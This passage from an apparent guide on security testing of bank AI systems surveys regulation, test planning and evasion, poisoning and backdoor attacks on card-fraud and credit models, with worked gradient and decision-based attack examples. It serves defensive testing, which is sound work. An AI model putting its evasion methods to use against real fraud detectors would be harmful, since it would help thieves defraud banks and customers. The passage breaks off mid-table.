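The entry on creditworthiness makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. This fits the purpose of the high-risk list, which is to protect people's safety and rights, because being refused a loan can affect a person's life more than a blocked card payment. But it puts the example bank's card-fraud model outside Article 15(5), which contains the law's clearest language on evasion and poisoning, even though criminals have more reason to attack that model than almost any other the bank owns. The duty to test fraud-detection systems comes from DORA instead.

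DORA already applies, but the EU has postponed the AI Act's credit and insurance duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, lenders can use Article 15(5) of the AI Act as a description of the attacks their AI systems will have to withstand.

### The United States

US bank regulators issued new guidance in April 2026 on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes poor decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses its results. The guidance still covers conventional fraud and credit models, but it excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a language model that reads customers' emails and acts on them.

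Under rules that the US banking agencies adopted in 2021, supervisory guidance does not have the force of law, and an agency cannot take enforcement action against a bank merely for departing from it. Guidance on model risk is also not fully suited to attacks, because it grew out of concern about unintentional errors. A validator who follows it may check whether a fraud model still works when customers' habits change, but not whether it still works after a thief has studied it.

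Several American rules require financial firms to test their security. The information security standards for banks under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law on financial services, require independent people to test key controls regularly, at a frequency based on the bank's own risk assessment. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, which covers many lenders that are not banks, generally requires a penetration test every year and vulnerability assessments every six months unless the firm monitors its systems continuously. New York's financial regulator also requires annual penetration tests from most of the firms it licenses. These rules cover information systems in general, so a firm could comply without testing attacks on its AI models, as it could under DORA.

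The Treasury's February 2026 framework for managing AI risk in financial services is advice and gives examiners no new rule to enforce. It adapts a general NIST framework to financial firms. A bank can use it to decide which controls an AI system needs, even if the system is a language model that the April guidance leaves out.

### The United Kingdom, Singapore and Hong Kong

British regulators mostly apply their existing rules to AI. The closest to adversarial testing are the operational resilience rules, which require banks, insurers and certain other firms to test whether they could keep important services running through a severe but plausible disruption. The Financial Conduct Authority's version requires firms to consider the corruption or manipulation of critical data. A firm could reasonably use poisoned training data as one such scenario, though the rule does not mention it. The test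 would measure whether a bank could continue to process payments after it discovered the poisoning, rather than how often an attack succeeds.

The Bank of England's supervisory arm sets out expectations for model risk in its statement SS1/23, which applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. It covers AI models and calls for independent validation. The Bank also runs CBEST, a threat-led penetration testing scheme for firms that regulators consider important. CBEST began in 2014, long before DORA. Like DORA's threat-led tests, it focuses on a firm's systems as a whole.

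The Monetary Authority of Singapore's notices are legally binding, and those on technology risk and cyber hygiene impose basic security duties. Breaking one of its guidelines is not an offence, but it may affect how the authority judges a firm's risk. The guidelines on technology risk management (2021) call for at least yearly penetration tests of systems accessible from the internet. They also describe an "adversarial attack simulation exercise", which is a red-team attack on a firm's people, processes and technology. A firm may complete this exercise without ever testing a model against altered inputs, which a reader from machine learning might expect the term to mean.

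The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025, covering oversight, risk assessment and controls throughout a system's life. Its 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in AI are advisory.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's 2019 AI principles for banks include rigorous validation and effective cybersecurity. The Authority's cybersecurity programme also uses simulated attacks based on threat intelligence for banks with greater exposure. The Securities and Futures Commission, which supervises brokers and fund managers, went further in a November 2024 circular on generative AI language models. It expects firms to test these models adversarially from time to time, where practicable. This is closer to an instruction to attack the model than anything in DORA, but it does not cover the scores used to block payments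 or grant loans.

### Should supervisors prescribe the tests?

Firms sometimes want more detail. In November 2025, someone asked EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, to define "end-to-end testing" in Article 25 of DORA and recommend tools for it, because interpretations varied. The question's published status is "rejected". If firms cannot agree on what a long-established software test involves, they are unlikely to agree on what simulating poisoning involves.

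Vague requirements also make results impossible to compare, since an attack success rate depends on which records the tester counts. A supervisor who receives one figure from each of twenty banks cannot tell which bank is weakest unless all twenty used the same method. Specific rules might also help banks that buy their models, because a supplier can refuse one customer who asks to attack its product but would find it harder to refuse if every bank had to ask.

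The best argument for leaving methods to firms is that a prescribed attack may be the wrong one. If a rule required a gradient attack, a bank with gradient-boosted trees could pass easily, whether or not its model was safe. A single limit on what the attacker can change would also fit some cases badly, because card thieves and loan applicants control different fields. Rules detailed enough to cover these differences would be long, and criminals would probably change their methods before legislators could amend the rules. Suppliers might also train their models to resist only the prescribed attack.

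Cost also matters, because a small insurer with one purchased pricing model would gain little from the testing programme that a large payments company needs. DORA already adjusts testing to a firm's size and risk. BaFin calls its guide a living document and can update it far more quickly than the EU can change a regulation.

DORA's rules for threat-led tests specify who may test, how often, on which systems and what the firm has to report, but they let intelligence about current threats determine the attacks. Supervisors could treat adversarial tests of important models the same way, requiring a firm to test each model at set intervals and to report what the attacker knew, which fields they could change, how many attempts they made and which records the tester counted. The firm would still choose the attack, but the supervisor could see from the report whether it was an easy one.

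## How is a security test of an AI system planned?

Supervisors mostly leave firms to decide how to attack their own models, so a bank has to design the test itself. Before anyone runs an attack, the plan should settle which attacker the testers imitate, how hard that attacker tries and what result counts as a pass. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, part of a free guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP, divides the work into eight steps, from setting objectives to retesting the system after repairs. A bank could share out the work like this:

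| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| List the AI systems and choose one | System owners make the list, the risk department chooses |
| Describe the attacker (threat model) | Testers, with fraud investigators and developers |
| Agree the rules of engagement | Testers, the system's owner and any supplier; an executive signs |
| Build a copy of the system | IT staff build it, testers check it |
| Choose the attacks | Testers |
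| Set the pass marks | The system's owner, with the risk department's approval |
| Run the attacks and write the report | Testers |
| Repair the system | Developers |
| Retest it | Testers |

The people who built a model should not test it. They tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they built it, which it is most likely to withstand. A failed test may also delay their own release. Testers from inside the bank should not report to the head of the modelling team. BaFin notes that firms commonly involve their risk, control and internal audit departments when they introduce an AI system, to a degree that depends on how critical the system is.

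Independent testers usually know less about the data than the developers do, so the developers should explain the system and answer questions, but they should not choose the attacks or judge the results. For tests of AI agents, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends teams with expertise in both machine learning and offensive security. A team testing a fraud model needs the same expertise, plus a fraud investigator who knows what thieves can do in practice.

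### Choosing the system and describing the attacker

An inventory of AI systems should cover more than the models. BaFin says a firm also has to identify and document training data, software libraries and hardware. For training data, the firm has to record where it came from, where it is stored and who is responsible for it. A tester can use the inventory to find places where someone could interfere with the system. At the example bank, these would include the database in which the disputes clerk labels frauds and the files that the contractor prepares.

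Some systems will be missing from the list. BaFin warns that software planned without AI can become an AI system by calling an outside AI model over the internet. The bank can look for such calls in its code and network traffic.

Few banks can test every system at once. A reasonable order depends on how much a wrong decision costs, how much an attacker would gain from it and how much of the input outsiders supply. The card-fraud model would come near the top, and a model that forecasts helpline calls near the bottom.

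The threat model then sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and how much effort they will make. Effort is easy to leave out, but it can decide the result. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester can't see inside the model, and black-box attacks on it find nothing harmful. But the assumed attacker is a machine-learning expert with several days available, so the tester trains a substitute model on a database of horse photographs and attacks that instead. Some of the altered photographs also fool the original model, one of them harmfully, so the system fails the test. The same system might have passed if the plan had allowed the attacker only an afternoon.

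MITRE's ATLAS catalogue helps testers avoid overlooking a method of attack. It groups methods by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as gaining access to a model, and gives each one a reference number. A bank and its supplier can use these numbers to make sure they are discussing the same method. A bank can't learn from the catalogue which attacks matter most to its business.

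FS-ISAC's framework is closer to finance. It links threats to weaknesses and security controls, which helps a bank find a remedy when a test reveals a problem. However, it concentrates on generative AI and covers white-box attacks less, so it suits a chatbot better than a fraud model. FS-ISAC does not recommend how much risk a firm should accept, because that depends on the firm and the use, so the bank has to set its own pass marks.

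### Rules of engagement and the test environment

The rules of engagement are a written agreement on what the testers may do. For a fraud model, they would list the systems, the dates, the cards testers may use and the largest payment they may attempt. They would also include whom to phone if something goes wrong and who may read the report, since a thief could use a list of payments that the model fails to catch.

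A supplier or cloud provider has to agree too if the test touches its systems, and the best time to get that agreement is before signing the contract. BaFin advises firms to secure audit rights that cover subcontractors supporting critical functions, so that auditors can see logs and training environments. A right to inspect a system does not necessarily include a right to attack it, so the bank should ask for both.

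Most of the testing belongs on an isolated copy of the system, where testers can make thousands of attempts without blocking a real customer's card. BaFin calls a secure, isolated environment essential for experimental development and testing. Besides the model, the copy needs to include the bank's hand-written rules and its practice of blocking a card after several refusals, because these also affect whether an attack works.

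Fields computed from a card's history are easy to get wrong in a test copy of the system. If the copy does not update the number of payments in the past 24 hours, a thief's fifth payment looks like the first, and the attack succeeds more often than it would against the live system. A copy can also make the bank look safer than it is. For example, the live system might approve small payments automatically when the model responds too slowly, and testers would miss that weakness if the copy always waited for a score.

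After finishing work on the copy, testers can send a few payments through the live system, using the bank's own cards, to check that it behaves like the copy.

### Choosing the attacks and tools

For evasion tests, OWASP AI Exchange recommends starting with a white-box attack if a real attacker could plausibly obtain the model. Testers then try a black-box attack, an attack prepared on a substitute model and, finally, input changes based on knowledge of the business. They can stop once they find a harmful input that a real attacker could produce, which is enough if the only question is whether the system fails. A bank that wants to estimate its losses should run all the attacks, because a weakness that any thief can exploit will probably cost more than one that only an insider can.

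Under the same guide, testers should also check whether the system can limit or stop the attacker's search, for example by blocking a card after a few refusals.

OWASP's other project, the AI Testing Guide, was first published on 26 November 2025 and provides repeatable tests for the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data (OWASP, 2025). Of its 32 tests, the most relevant to a fraud model are those for evasion, poisoned training sets, supply-chain tampering and model extraction (copying a model by querying it). Many of the others, such as those for prompt injection and hallucinations, suit language models. No test has "backdoor" in its title, so a bank that chose its tests by title alone could forget to test for backdoors.

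NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a method for planning evaluations. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the framework as a draft, AI 200-2, in August 2026 and invited comments until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026), the assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that collect data on different aspects of performance, called "Blocks". A bank could use the method to plan test attacks and ordinary validation together, but would still have to choose the attacks. The method may change after the consultation, and NIST has also been preparing a separate proposal for a formal standard on the same subject.

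Several open-source tools can run the attacks. OWASP AI Exchange reviews five for models that make predictions or classify things:

| Tool | Data it handles | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Tabular data, text, images, audio, video | Evasion, poisoning during development, copying of the model, leaks about training data |
| Armory | Tabular data, text, images, audio, video | Evasion, poisoning during development, prompt injection |
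| Foolbox | Text, images | Evasion |
| DeepSec | Text, images | Evasion |
| TextAttack | Text | Evasion |

ART is the natural choice for the example bank because, according to the review, it is the only one of the first four tools that supports XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, the common software libraries for gradient-boosted trees. TextAttack handles only text, but an insurer could use it on a model that reads descriptions of losses. Chatbots are tested with separate tools, such as Promptfoo.

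None of these tools includes rules for which payments are valid or which fields a thief can change, so the bank has to write those rules itself. OWASP AI Exchange also warns that the tools mostly contain published attacks, and that passing their tests gives no assurance against a new attack.

### A plan for the card-fraud model

The pass marks should be based on financial losses, because an attack success rate means little until someone works out how much money would be lost. Suppose the example bank handles 100,000 payments a month, so its model blocks 150 frauds and misses 50. An average fraud is worth €500, but a thief who disguises payments has to spend less and gets about €200 from each card. The bank's head of payments decides that evasion by ordinary thieves may add at most €3,000 a month to fraud losses.

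If every thief whom the model now blocks used the attack, and a share s of them succeeded, the extra monthly loss would be

150 × s × €200 = €30,000 × s.

The limit of €3,000 therefore allows a success rate of 10%. With these fictional figures, the plan could fit on a page:

- System: the card-fraud model due for release, with its hand-written rules and card-history calculations.
- Testers: two members of the security team and a fraud investigator, none of whom worked on the model.
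- Place: an isolated copy, followed by ten payments on the live system with the bank's own cards.
- Check before starting: the copy makes the same decisions as the live system on last month's payments.
- Stop at once if: a test payment affects a real customer.

| Attack and attacker | Budget | Loss to measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box evasion by a thief who sets the amount, time and merchant | 300 cards, up to 5 payments on each | Value of the approved payments | At most 20 cards succeed, for €200 each on average or less |
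| White-box evasion by a former employee with a copy of the model | 300 cards, one day of computing, 1 payment on each | Value of the approved payments | At most 75 cards succeed, for €200 each on average or less |
| Poisoning by a disputes clerk who relabels frauds as genuine | 10 training runs, 100 changed labels in each | Value of the extra frauds missed in a month | In every run, checks stop the release or the extra loss stays below €3,000 |
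| Backdoor planted by a contractor who prepares training data | 5 triggers, 100 altered records for each | Up to €75,000 a month, the value of all the frauds the model now blocks | Checks find all 5 triggers before release |

Each simulated card in the evasion tests starts from a different fraud that the model blocks, and the attack succeeds if the model approves at least one altered payment. The bank needs two months of records to find 300 such frauds. It accepts a higher success rate for the former employee, up to 30%, because it thinks model theft is much rarer than card theft. That judgement could be wrong, so the plan should record it and name the person who made it.

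As a comparison for the poisoning test, the bank should also train ten models without any changed labels, because training often involves some randomness and two models trained on clean data can differ slightly in the number of frauds they catch. For the backdoor test, one group of testers plants the triggers and another looks for them without knowing what they are.

Under the OWASP AI Exchange's stricter general rule, a system fails if testers find a realistic input that causes unacceptable harm. It adds that one such input may be enough in some uses, while others require a series. A bank loses little from a single disguised payment of €200, but a working trigger could let through every stolen card a gang has, so the plan allows no failures in tests for triggers.

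The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, so that developers can't pass the test just by blocking more payments. Any repaired version should block at least as many of the unaltered frauds as before, and no more than the 100 genuine payments a month that the system blocks now.

### What a count of failures supports

Suppose that the attack fails on all 300 cards. The true success rate, p, could still be above zero, because the testers may have been unlucky. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

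(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If the true success rate were above about 1%, a run of 300 failures would happen less than one time in twenty. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper bound, which is about 10% for 30 attempts and about 0.1% for 3,000.

For the same reason, the pass mark for the thief is 20 cards rather than 30, which would be exactly 10% of 300. With 20 successes, the observed rate is 6.7% and the upper bound is just under 10%. With 30, the true rate could easily be higher than the bank's limit.

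A low success rate can still lead to a large loss. At 1%, a gang with 5,000 stolen cards would expect about 50 to work.

The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent, and many tests break this condition without anyone noticing. A tester could take ten blocked frauds and try 30 small variations of each. If all variations of a fraud fail for the same reason, the test is closer to ten attempts than to 300, and the upper bound is about 26%. Frauds by the same gang can also resemble each other, so testers should draw their sample from many cards, merchants and weeks. They should also set the number of attempts in advance, because stopping when the results look good makes the bound too low.

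Small tests are weak evidence of a high detection rate. If the checks find all five planted backdoors, the bank can conclude with 95% confidence only that they find at least 55% of backdoors planted in the same way. The bank would need about 59 detections in a row to show a rate of at least 95% at the same confidence level.

These bounds apply only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test, from similar frauds and with the same method and budget. NIST makes a related distinction for language models in AI 800-3 (February 2026), between accuracy on a benchmark's questions and accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. Even a test that covered a wider range of stolen cards would leave out a thief who has found a new method.

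Real attackers also learn from their results. A thief who gets one payment through can repeat the pattern on all the other cards, and the success rate may then rise from 1% to nearly 100%. Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences, recently including many for language models, by tailoring their attacks to each defence. According to OWASP AI Exchange, resistance to automatically generated variations of a prompt injection attack mainly stops people who make no effort, because the tools that produce the variations are easy to obtain.

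No statistical formula covers an opponent who changes method, but the bank can plan a second round of testing for this case. It could tell the testers exactly how the defence works and give them another week to get around it. It should report that round separately, because those attempts build on each other and so the 1% bound does not apply.

### Running the test and repairing the system

Testers first run unaltered records through the test copy of the system. If the copy fails to block a fraud that the live system blocks, an attack based on that fraud will appear to succeed even if the testers' changes to the record had no effect. OWASP AI Exchange gives the same advice for AI agents, because testers otherwise can't tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked.

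During the test, the testers record every attempt, including failed ones, along with the model version and the tool's settings. They don't change the pass marks. If a mark turns out to be badly chosen, they finish the test, report the result against the original mark and propose a better one for next time.

The report should give the number of attempts and successes for each attack, the money lost and enough detail for someone else to repeat the attack. It should also list what the testers did not try. OWASP AI Exchange treats gaps in the coverage of agent tests as findings, which is a good rule for fraud models too. Otherwise, a manager who reads "no successful attacks" may assume that the testers looked for backdoors when they ran out of time before doing so.

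The developers then decide how to repair the weakness, which may not require a new model. If thieves succeed by making five small payments in an hour, a limit on payments per card may be cheaper than retraining. If the model relies too much on the time of day, the developers might have to retrain it to give that field less weight. The head of payments decides whether to accept any risk that remains.

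In the retest, the testers repeat the successful attacks and then run the whole test again on new cards. If they used only the original 300 cards, the developers could fix those cases without fixing the underlying weakness. The testers also need to try new attacks, because a repair can open another gap. A limit of four payments an hour may stop the original attack but not a thief who waits until the next hour.

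### When to repeat the test

A retrained model may rely on different fields even if its precision and recall are unchanged. The bank can run the two evasion tests automatically before each release, and it should also repeat the search for backdoors whenever a new person or supplier has prepared the data.

A change in the data can matter even if the model isn't retrained. The company that runs the card terminals might start coding merchants differently, so that a risky type of shop looks like a safe one. If the bank adds a delivery address field, the thief can edit that too, so the threat model needs revising before testers repeat the attacks.

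Supplier updates are harder to notice. If the bank holds the model file, it can use a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* recommends recording the approved model's checksum after training, then comparing it before release and at every update. This would reveal that someone replaced the file later, but not that the approved version already contained a backdoor.

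A bank that uses a model on the supplier's servers has no model file to check for changes. It can instead send the same few hundred test payments every day and compare the scores, as long as these payments don't alter any card's history. A sudden change in the scores suggests an update, and the bank should ask the supplier what changed and repeat the attacks. Unchanged scores are weaker evidence that there was no update, because an update may affect only payments unlike those in the daily set. The contract should therefore also require the supplier to announce updates in advance.

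## How is an evasion attack simulated, and how often does it succeed?

In experiments on fraud and credit models, the success rates of evasion attacks range from about 3% to 97%. Much of that spread comes from the testers' choices about which fields the attacker may change, by how much, and whether the altered record must be valid. A bank makes the same choices when it runs the evasion tests in its plan.

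### Following the gradient

The tester starts with a record that the model judges correctly, such as a fraud it blocks. The model's loss is a number that grows as the score moves away from the true label, and the gradient shows which way to move each field to make it grow. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in that direction:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Proj_ε( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y) ) )

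Here t counts the steps, α is the step size, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each field moves up or down by α. Proj_ε then keeps each field within ε of its original value. An older attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

Suppose a logistic regression scores payments on two fields, the amount (weight 2) and how close the purchase is to midday (weight −1). A fraudulent payment has rescaled values of 0.6 and −0.2. The weighted sum is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × (−0.2) = 1.4, which converts to a fraud score of 0.80, and the bank blocks everything above 0.5. With ε = 0.5, FGSM lowers the amount to 0.1 and raises the midday value to 0.3. The sum falls to −0.1 and the score to 0.48, so the payment passes.

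In a logistic regression, the gradient has the same direction everywhere, so PGD's forty small steps end at the same point as FGSM's one large step. In a neural network, the direction can change between steps, so PGD may find an evasion that FGSM misses.

Fields have different units, so testers rescale them first, and the amount of money ε represents depends on the scale. Zeng and colleagues and *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* both set ε to 0.1 on loans from Lending Club, but they allow very different changes. Zeng and colleagues measure fields in standard deviations, so a loan amount can change by roughly $840, based on the standard deviation in the credit-scoring study's sample. The credit-scoring study rescales each field to run from 0 to 1, so ε is a tenth of the field's whole range. The highest income in its raw data is $8.7 million, so an applicant could add about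 $870,000 to their income and stay within the limit, unless data cleaning removed such high incomes.

### Attacking trees without a gradient

Gradient-boosted trees have no useful gradient, but a tester can train a neural network to imitate them and attack the imitation. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, did this to boosted trees built with XGBoost, using network traffic records. They trained a neural network to reproduce XGBoost's probabilities, ran 50 steps of a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack against it, and then gave the altered records to XGBoost. They used the same procedure on two other models, and in most settings it beat random changes of the same size.

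A bank should run the same comparison with random changes, because otherwise a tester may attribute failures to the attack that any small disturbance would have caused. The method needs the model's probabilities, which an employee might see but a card thief does not.

Other attacks only send records to the model and observe its answers. Square Attack needs the model's score, because it changes randomly chosen fields and keeps the changes that move the score towards the result the attacker wants. HopSkipJump, which needs only the decision, finds a record close to the boundary between approval and refusal, sends small variations to learn which way the boundary runs, and moves along it towards the original record.

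In the first stage, the attacker looks for the boundary between blocked and approved payments, here by changing only the amount. If the bank blocks a payment at €900 and approves it at €100, the attacker tries €500, then the midpoint of whichever half still contains the boundary. Eight attempts narrow the €800 gap to about €3. A tester can do this in a moment on a copy of the system, but a thief's attempts change the card's history.

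HopSkipJump can be much stronger than Square Attack against the same tree-based model. On the European card payments in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. The comparison may not be quite fair, because HopSkipJump in its usual form searches for the smallest change that works, with no fixed limit on the size of that change. Still, a bank that had run only Square Attack would have thought its model was almost unaffected by evasion attacks.

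If the attacker controls few fields, a tester with a copy of the trees may be able to try every relevant combination. A tree model's score changes only when a field crosses a threshold in one of the trees. Suppose the trees at the example bank split the amount at 60 values, giving 61 ranges, and the thief can also choose among 24 hours and 20 types of merchant. That makes 61 × 24 × 20 = 29,280 combinations with possibly different scores. A computer can try all of them for each blocked fraud, recomputing any field that depends on the amount, hour or merchant type. If none passes, no single payment within those choices would get that fraud through.

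### Keeping the altered record valid

Attack methods designed for images treat each input value as free to change independently of the others. This works because an image with a few changed pixels is still a valid image. But the fields in a financial record depend on each other, and a gradient attack will usually break the rules that connect them.

Loans are a clear case. The monthly instalment follows from the amount P, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months n:

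instalment = P · r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attacker lowers the amount to $9,500, the instalment must fall to $315.54. But PGD changes the amount and the instalment separately, each in whichever direction helps the attack, so it might produce an invalid record, such as a $9,500 loan with a $340 instalment.

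Categories cause a similar problem. Models often represent card type as several columns, with a 1 in the column for the card's type and a 0 in the others. A gradient step turns these values into fractions, so the card ends up encoded as part Visa and part Mastercard.

Salah Ghamizi and colleagues applied rules of this kind to credit scoring in 2020, in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*. Zeng and colleagues cite that work for its formal account of such rules, which cover fields that must not change, permitted values and relationships between fields. A tester can run an ordinary attack and discard the invalid records afterwards, or repair the record after each step of the attack, which researchers call projection onto the set of valid records. To repair the loan record, the tester lets the attack change the amount and then overwrites the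 instalment with the value from the formula. To repair the card type, the tester sets the largest column to 1 and the others to 0.

To keep the attack to fields that the attacker can change, testers add a mask m, a row of ones and zeros with a 1 for each such field. With both parts built in, a step becomes

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( Proj_ε( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + m ⊙ Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ ) )

where Δ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the change the attack proposes, ⊙ multiplies field by field and Π repairs the record.

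Deciding which features the mask lets an attacker change takes judgement. Zeng and colleagues treat credit-bureau records as out of a borrower's reach, while *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* lets the attacker change balances on existing credit lines. Both are defensible, since a borrower can't falsify a balance but can pay it down before applying. A mask of ones and zeros also doesn't capture indirect control. The thief at the example bank can't edit the number of payments in the past 24 hours, but can reduce it by waiting a day.

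### How much the test design changes the result

*FraudBench*, a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, measures the effect of these choices by running the same attack under different rules. It covers a neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the scores of a neural network, XGBoost and a logistic regression. The main attack on the neural network is an improved form of ten-step PGD.

In the first protocol, the attack alters records without checking that they stay valid. The second uses the same altered records but discards the invalid ones, and the third repairs each record during the attack. The last protocol adds the mask. The table counts flips, meaning changed predictions, on records that are still valid, averaged over three runs.

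| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Repair built in | Repair and mask built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| European card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |

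The European payments serve as a control. Their publisher disguised almost all the fields, so nobody can write validity rules for them, and discarding invalid records changes nothing.

On the loan data, the attack found many ways to fool the model, but almost all broke the instalment formula or another rule. Discarding those invalid records makes the model look nearly immune. When the attack corrected the instalment during the search, it found hundreds of times as many valid evasions. The benchmark drew a tenth of the records and used a fifth of those for testing, so this version of the attack succeeded on 2,832 of about 26,800 loans, or roughly one in ten.

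The mask raised the number of valid flips even though it takes fields away from the attacker. The repair had fixed only the instalment, and the mask stopped the attack from breaking other rules, such as the one that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. The total number of flips barely changed, because the fields that borrowers control were enough to change the prediction. With repair alone, there were about 2,829 flips (the number of valid flips divided by the 73.2% share that were valid). With the mask there were 2,832, all of them valid.

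For the online payments, the same calculation gives about 198 flips before the mask and four after it. The number falls because the model relies mostly on fields that only the payment company controls, and the mask removes them. The researchers call their mask conservative, however, and a thief with some indirect influence over those fields might achieve more than four flips.

PR-AUC can be misleading here too. On the loans, it fell from 0.308 to 0.105 under attack, well below the 0.20 of a random ranking. A model that ranked every defaulter below every good borrower would score about 0.11, so the attack had almost reversed the ranking. On the online payments, PR-AUC after discarding invalid records was 0.433, the same as on unaltered records. No valid evasions remained, so this figure gives no information about attacks.

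The benchmark counts every flipped prediction, including those where the attack made a good borrower look risky. Those flips don't help a fraudster, so the total overstates how many frauds got through. The benchmark also understates what a fraudster could do, because its attacks can't change a category. That would require one column to go from 0 to 1, which a limit of 0.1 never allows, so the repair always restores the original card type or loan term. The simulated thief can lower the amount slightly but can't choose a different kind of shop.

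The benchmark's largest gap is that it has no result for XGBoost against an attacker who is limited to realistic fields. The main attack needs a gradient, which tree models like XGBoost don't provide, and the researchers ran Square Attack only without repair or mask. Without those limits, Square Attack caused 2,797 flips in the neural network on the loans and 290 in XGBoost. On the online payments, XGBoost again had fewer flips, but its PR-AUC under attack was 0.037, lower than the neural network's 0.109. Which model is safer depends on whether the bank uses the score to block payments or to rank them for investigators.

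The European payments also provide very few frauds on which to measure recall. Only about ten frauds appear in 2% of that dataset, so each missed fraud lowers recall by about ten percentage points.

### Experiments on card fraud

Few attacks on financial models have been published. Dyrmishi and colleagues classed only five of their 53 studies as financial. An early published attack is *Evasion Attacks Against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), by Michele Carminati and colleagues. According to Lunghi and colleagues, the main earlier work in this area attacked a realistic detector called BankSealer and assumed that criminals had infected the customer's device with malware. The criminals could then see the customer's past payments and either imitate them or train a substitute model on similar data, possibly from another bank. This approach takes card history into account, but infecting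 a device takes far more effort than stealing a card number.

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assumed more access to the model and imposed no validity rules. They trained a logistic regression on the European card payments and used FGSM to attack the frauds it caught. Recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56, so the model now missed about 39% of the frauds it had caught before. They then gave the 36 records that had evaded the model to a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, and 34 evaded it too.

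A thief could not have made these changes, because every field in the dataset except time and amount is a weighted mixture of original fields that the publisher keeps secret. The attack shifted each of these mixtures by 2.2 in whichever direction helped, and there may be no real payment that matches the result. In the paper's example, the amount changed only from 19.73 to 17.53. The experiment is good evidence that an attack on one model can carry over to a very different one, but it provides little evidence about attacks using real payments.

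The 94% transfer rate covers only records that had already evaded the logistic regression. Of the roughly 90 frauds that the regression originally caught, about 38% evaded both models.

Recall stopped falling once the shift reached 2.2, and Fok and colleagues suggest that larger changes may make the records unrealistic or no longer affect the classification. This explanation is hard to reconcile with a logistic regression, whose weighted sum keeps falling as the shift grows. The attack may instead have stopped working on the remaining frauds. If a score is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, the gradient is zero and FGSM does not change the record. A tester who sees a plateau should try another attack before concluding that the model is robust.

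The attack by Lunghi and colleagues is closer to what a thief could attempt, because it has no access to the model, its scores or any training data. It uses reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and reward. The program keeps a probability distribution over the payment fields a thief can set, draws a payment from it, submits the payment and receives only the result, approved or not. Each approval makes the program more likely to draw similar payments.

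The researchers compared this with mimicry, in which the attacker has a sample of genuine payments and draws new ones that resemble them. In one set of tests on simulated payments, the thief could neither see nor change the histories of the card and the shop's terminal:

| Model | Frauds missed without an attack | Mimicry | Learning, first 300 frauds | Learning, first 4,000 frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
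| Random forest | 18% | 26% | 24% | 28% |
| Neural network | 19% | 33% | 80% | 97% |

The two models looked equally good in ordinary validation. The thief gained little from 4,000 attempts against the forest, but the neural network was letting most frauds through within the first 300. This may be partly because a tree's score stays flat beyond its last threshold while a network's keeps changing, so a network can give very low scores to odd combinations that were not in its training data.

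The forest was weaker when the simulated thief could set every field. The attack then succeeded 75% of the time on average over 4,000 frauds, and mimicry reached 86%. On the European payments, when a quarter of the fields were fixed and half were hidden, the learning attack succeeded on average 64% of the time against the forest and 96% against the network. The researchers chose those fields at random because the meaning of the fields is secret, so the simulated data gives a better idea of which fields matter. They also balanced frauds and genuine payments in all their data, which probably gave the models different thresholds from those a bank would use.

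These results support the common preference for trees in fraud detection, as long as the thief controls few fields. They also give banks a reason to include a learning attack in their tests. A gang with 300 cards could plausibly make the first 300 attempts in the table.

### Experiments on credit

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* attacked three models on nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans: a logistic regression, a neural network, and a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) adapted to tables. The gradient attacks pushed defaulters towards the "fully paid" label, and could change only income, debt-to-income ratio, and the balance and utilisation of revolving credit, such as credit cards.

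The study reports recall instead of attack success rates. Each model approved the same share of good borrowers under these attacks as before, so the fall in recall shows how many defaulters got through. The table gives that number as a share of the defaulters each model caught before the attack. DeepFool looks for the nearest point at which the decision changes, without a fixed limit on how far it can change the input.

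| Model | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
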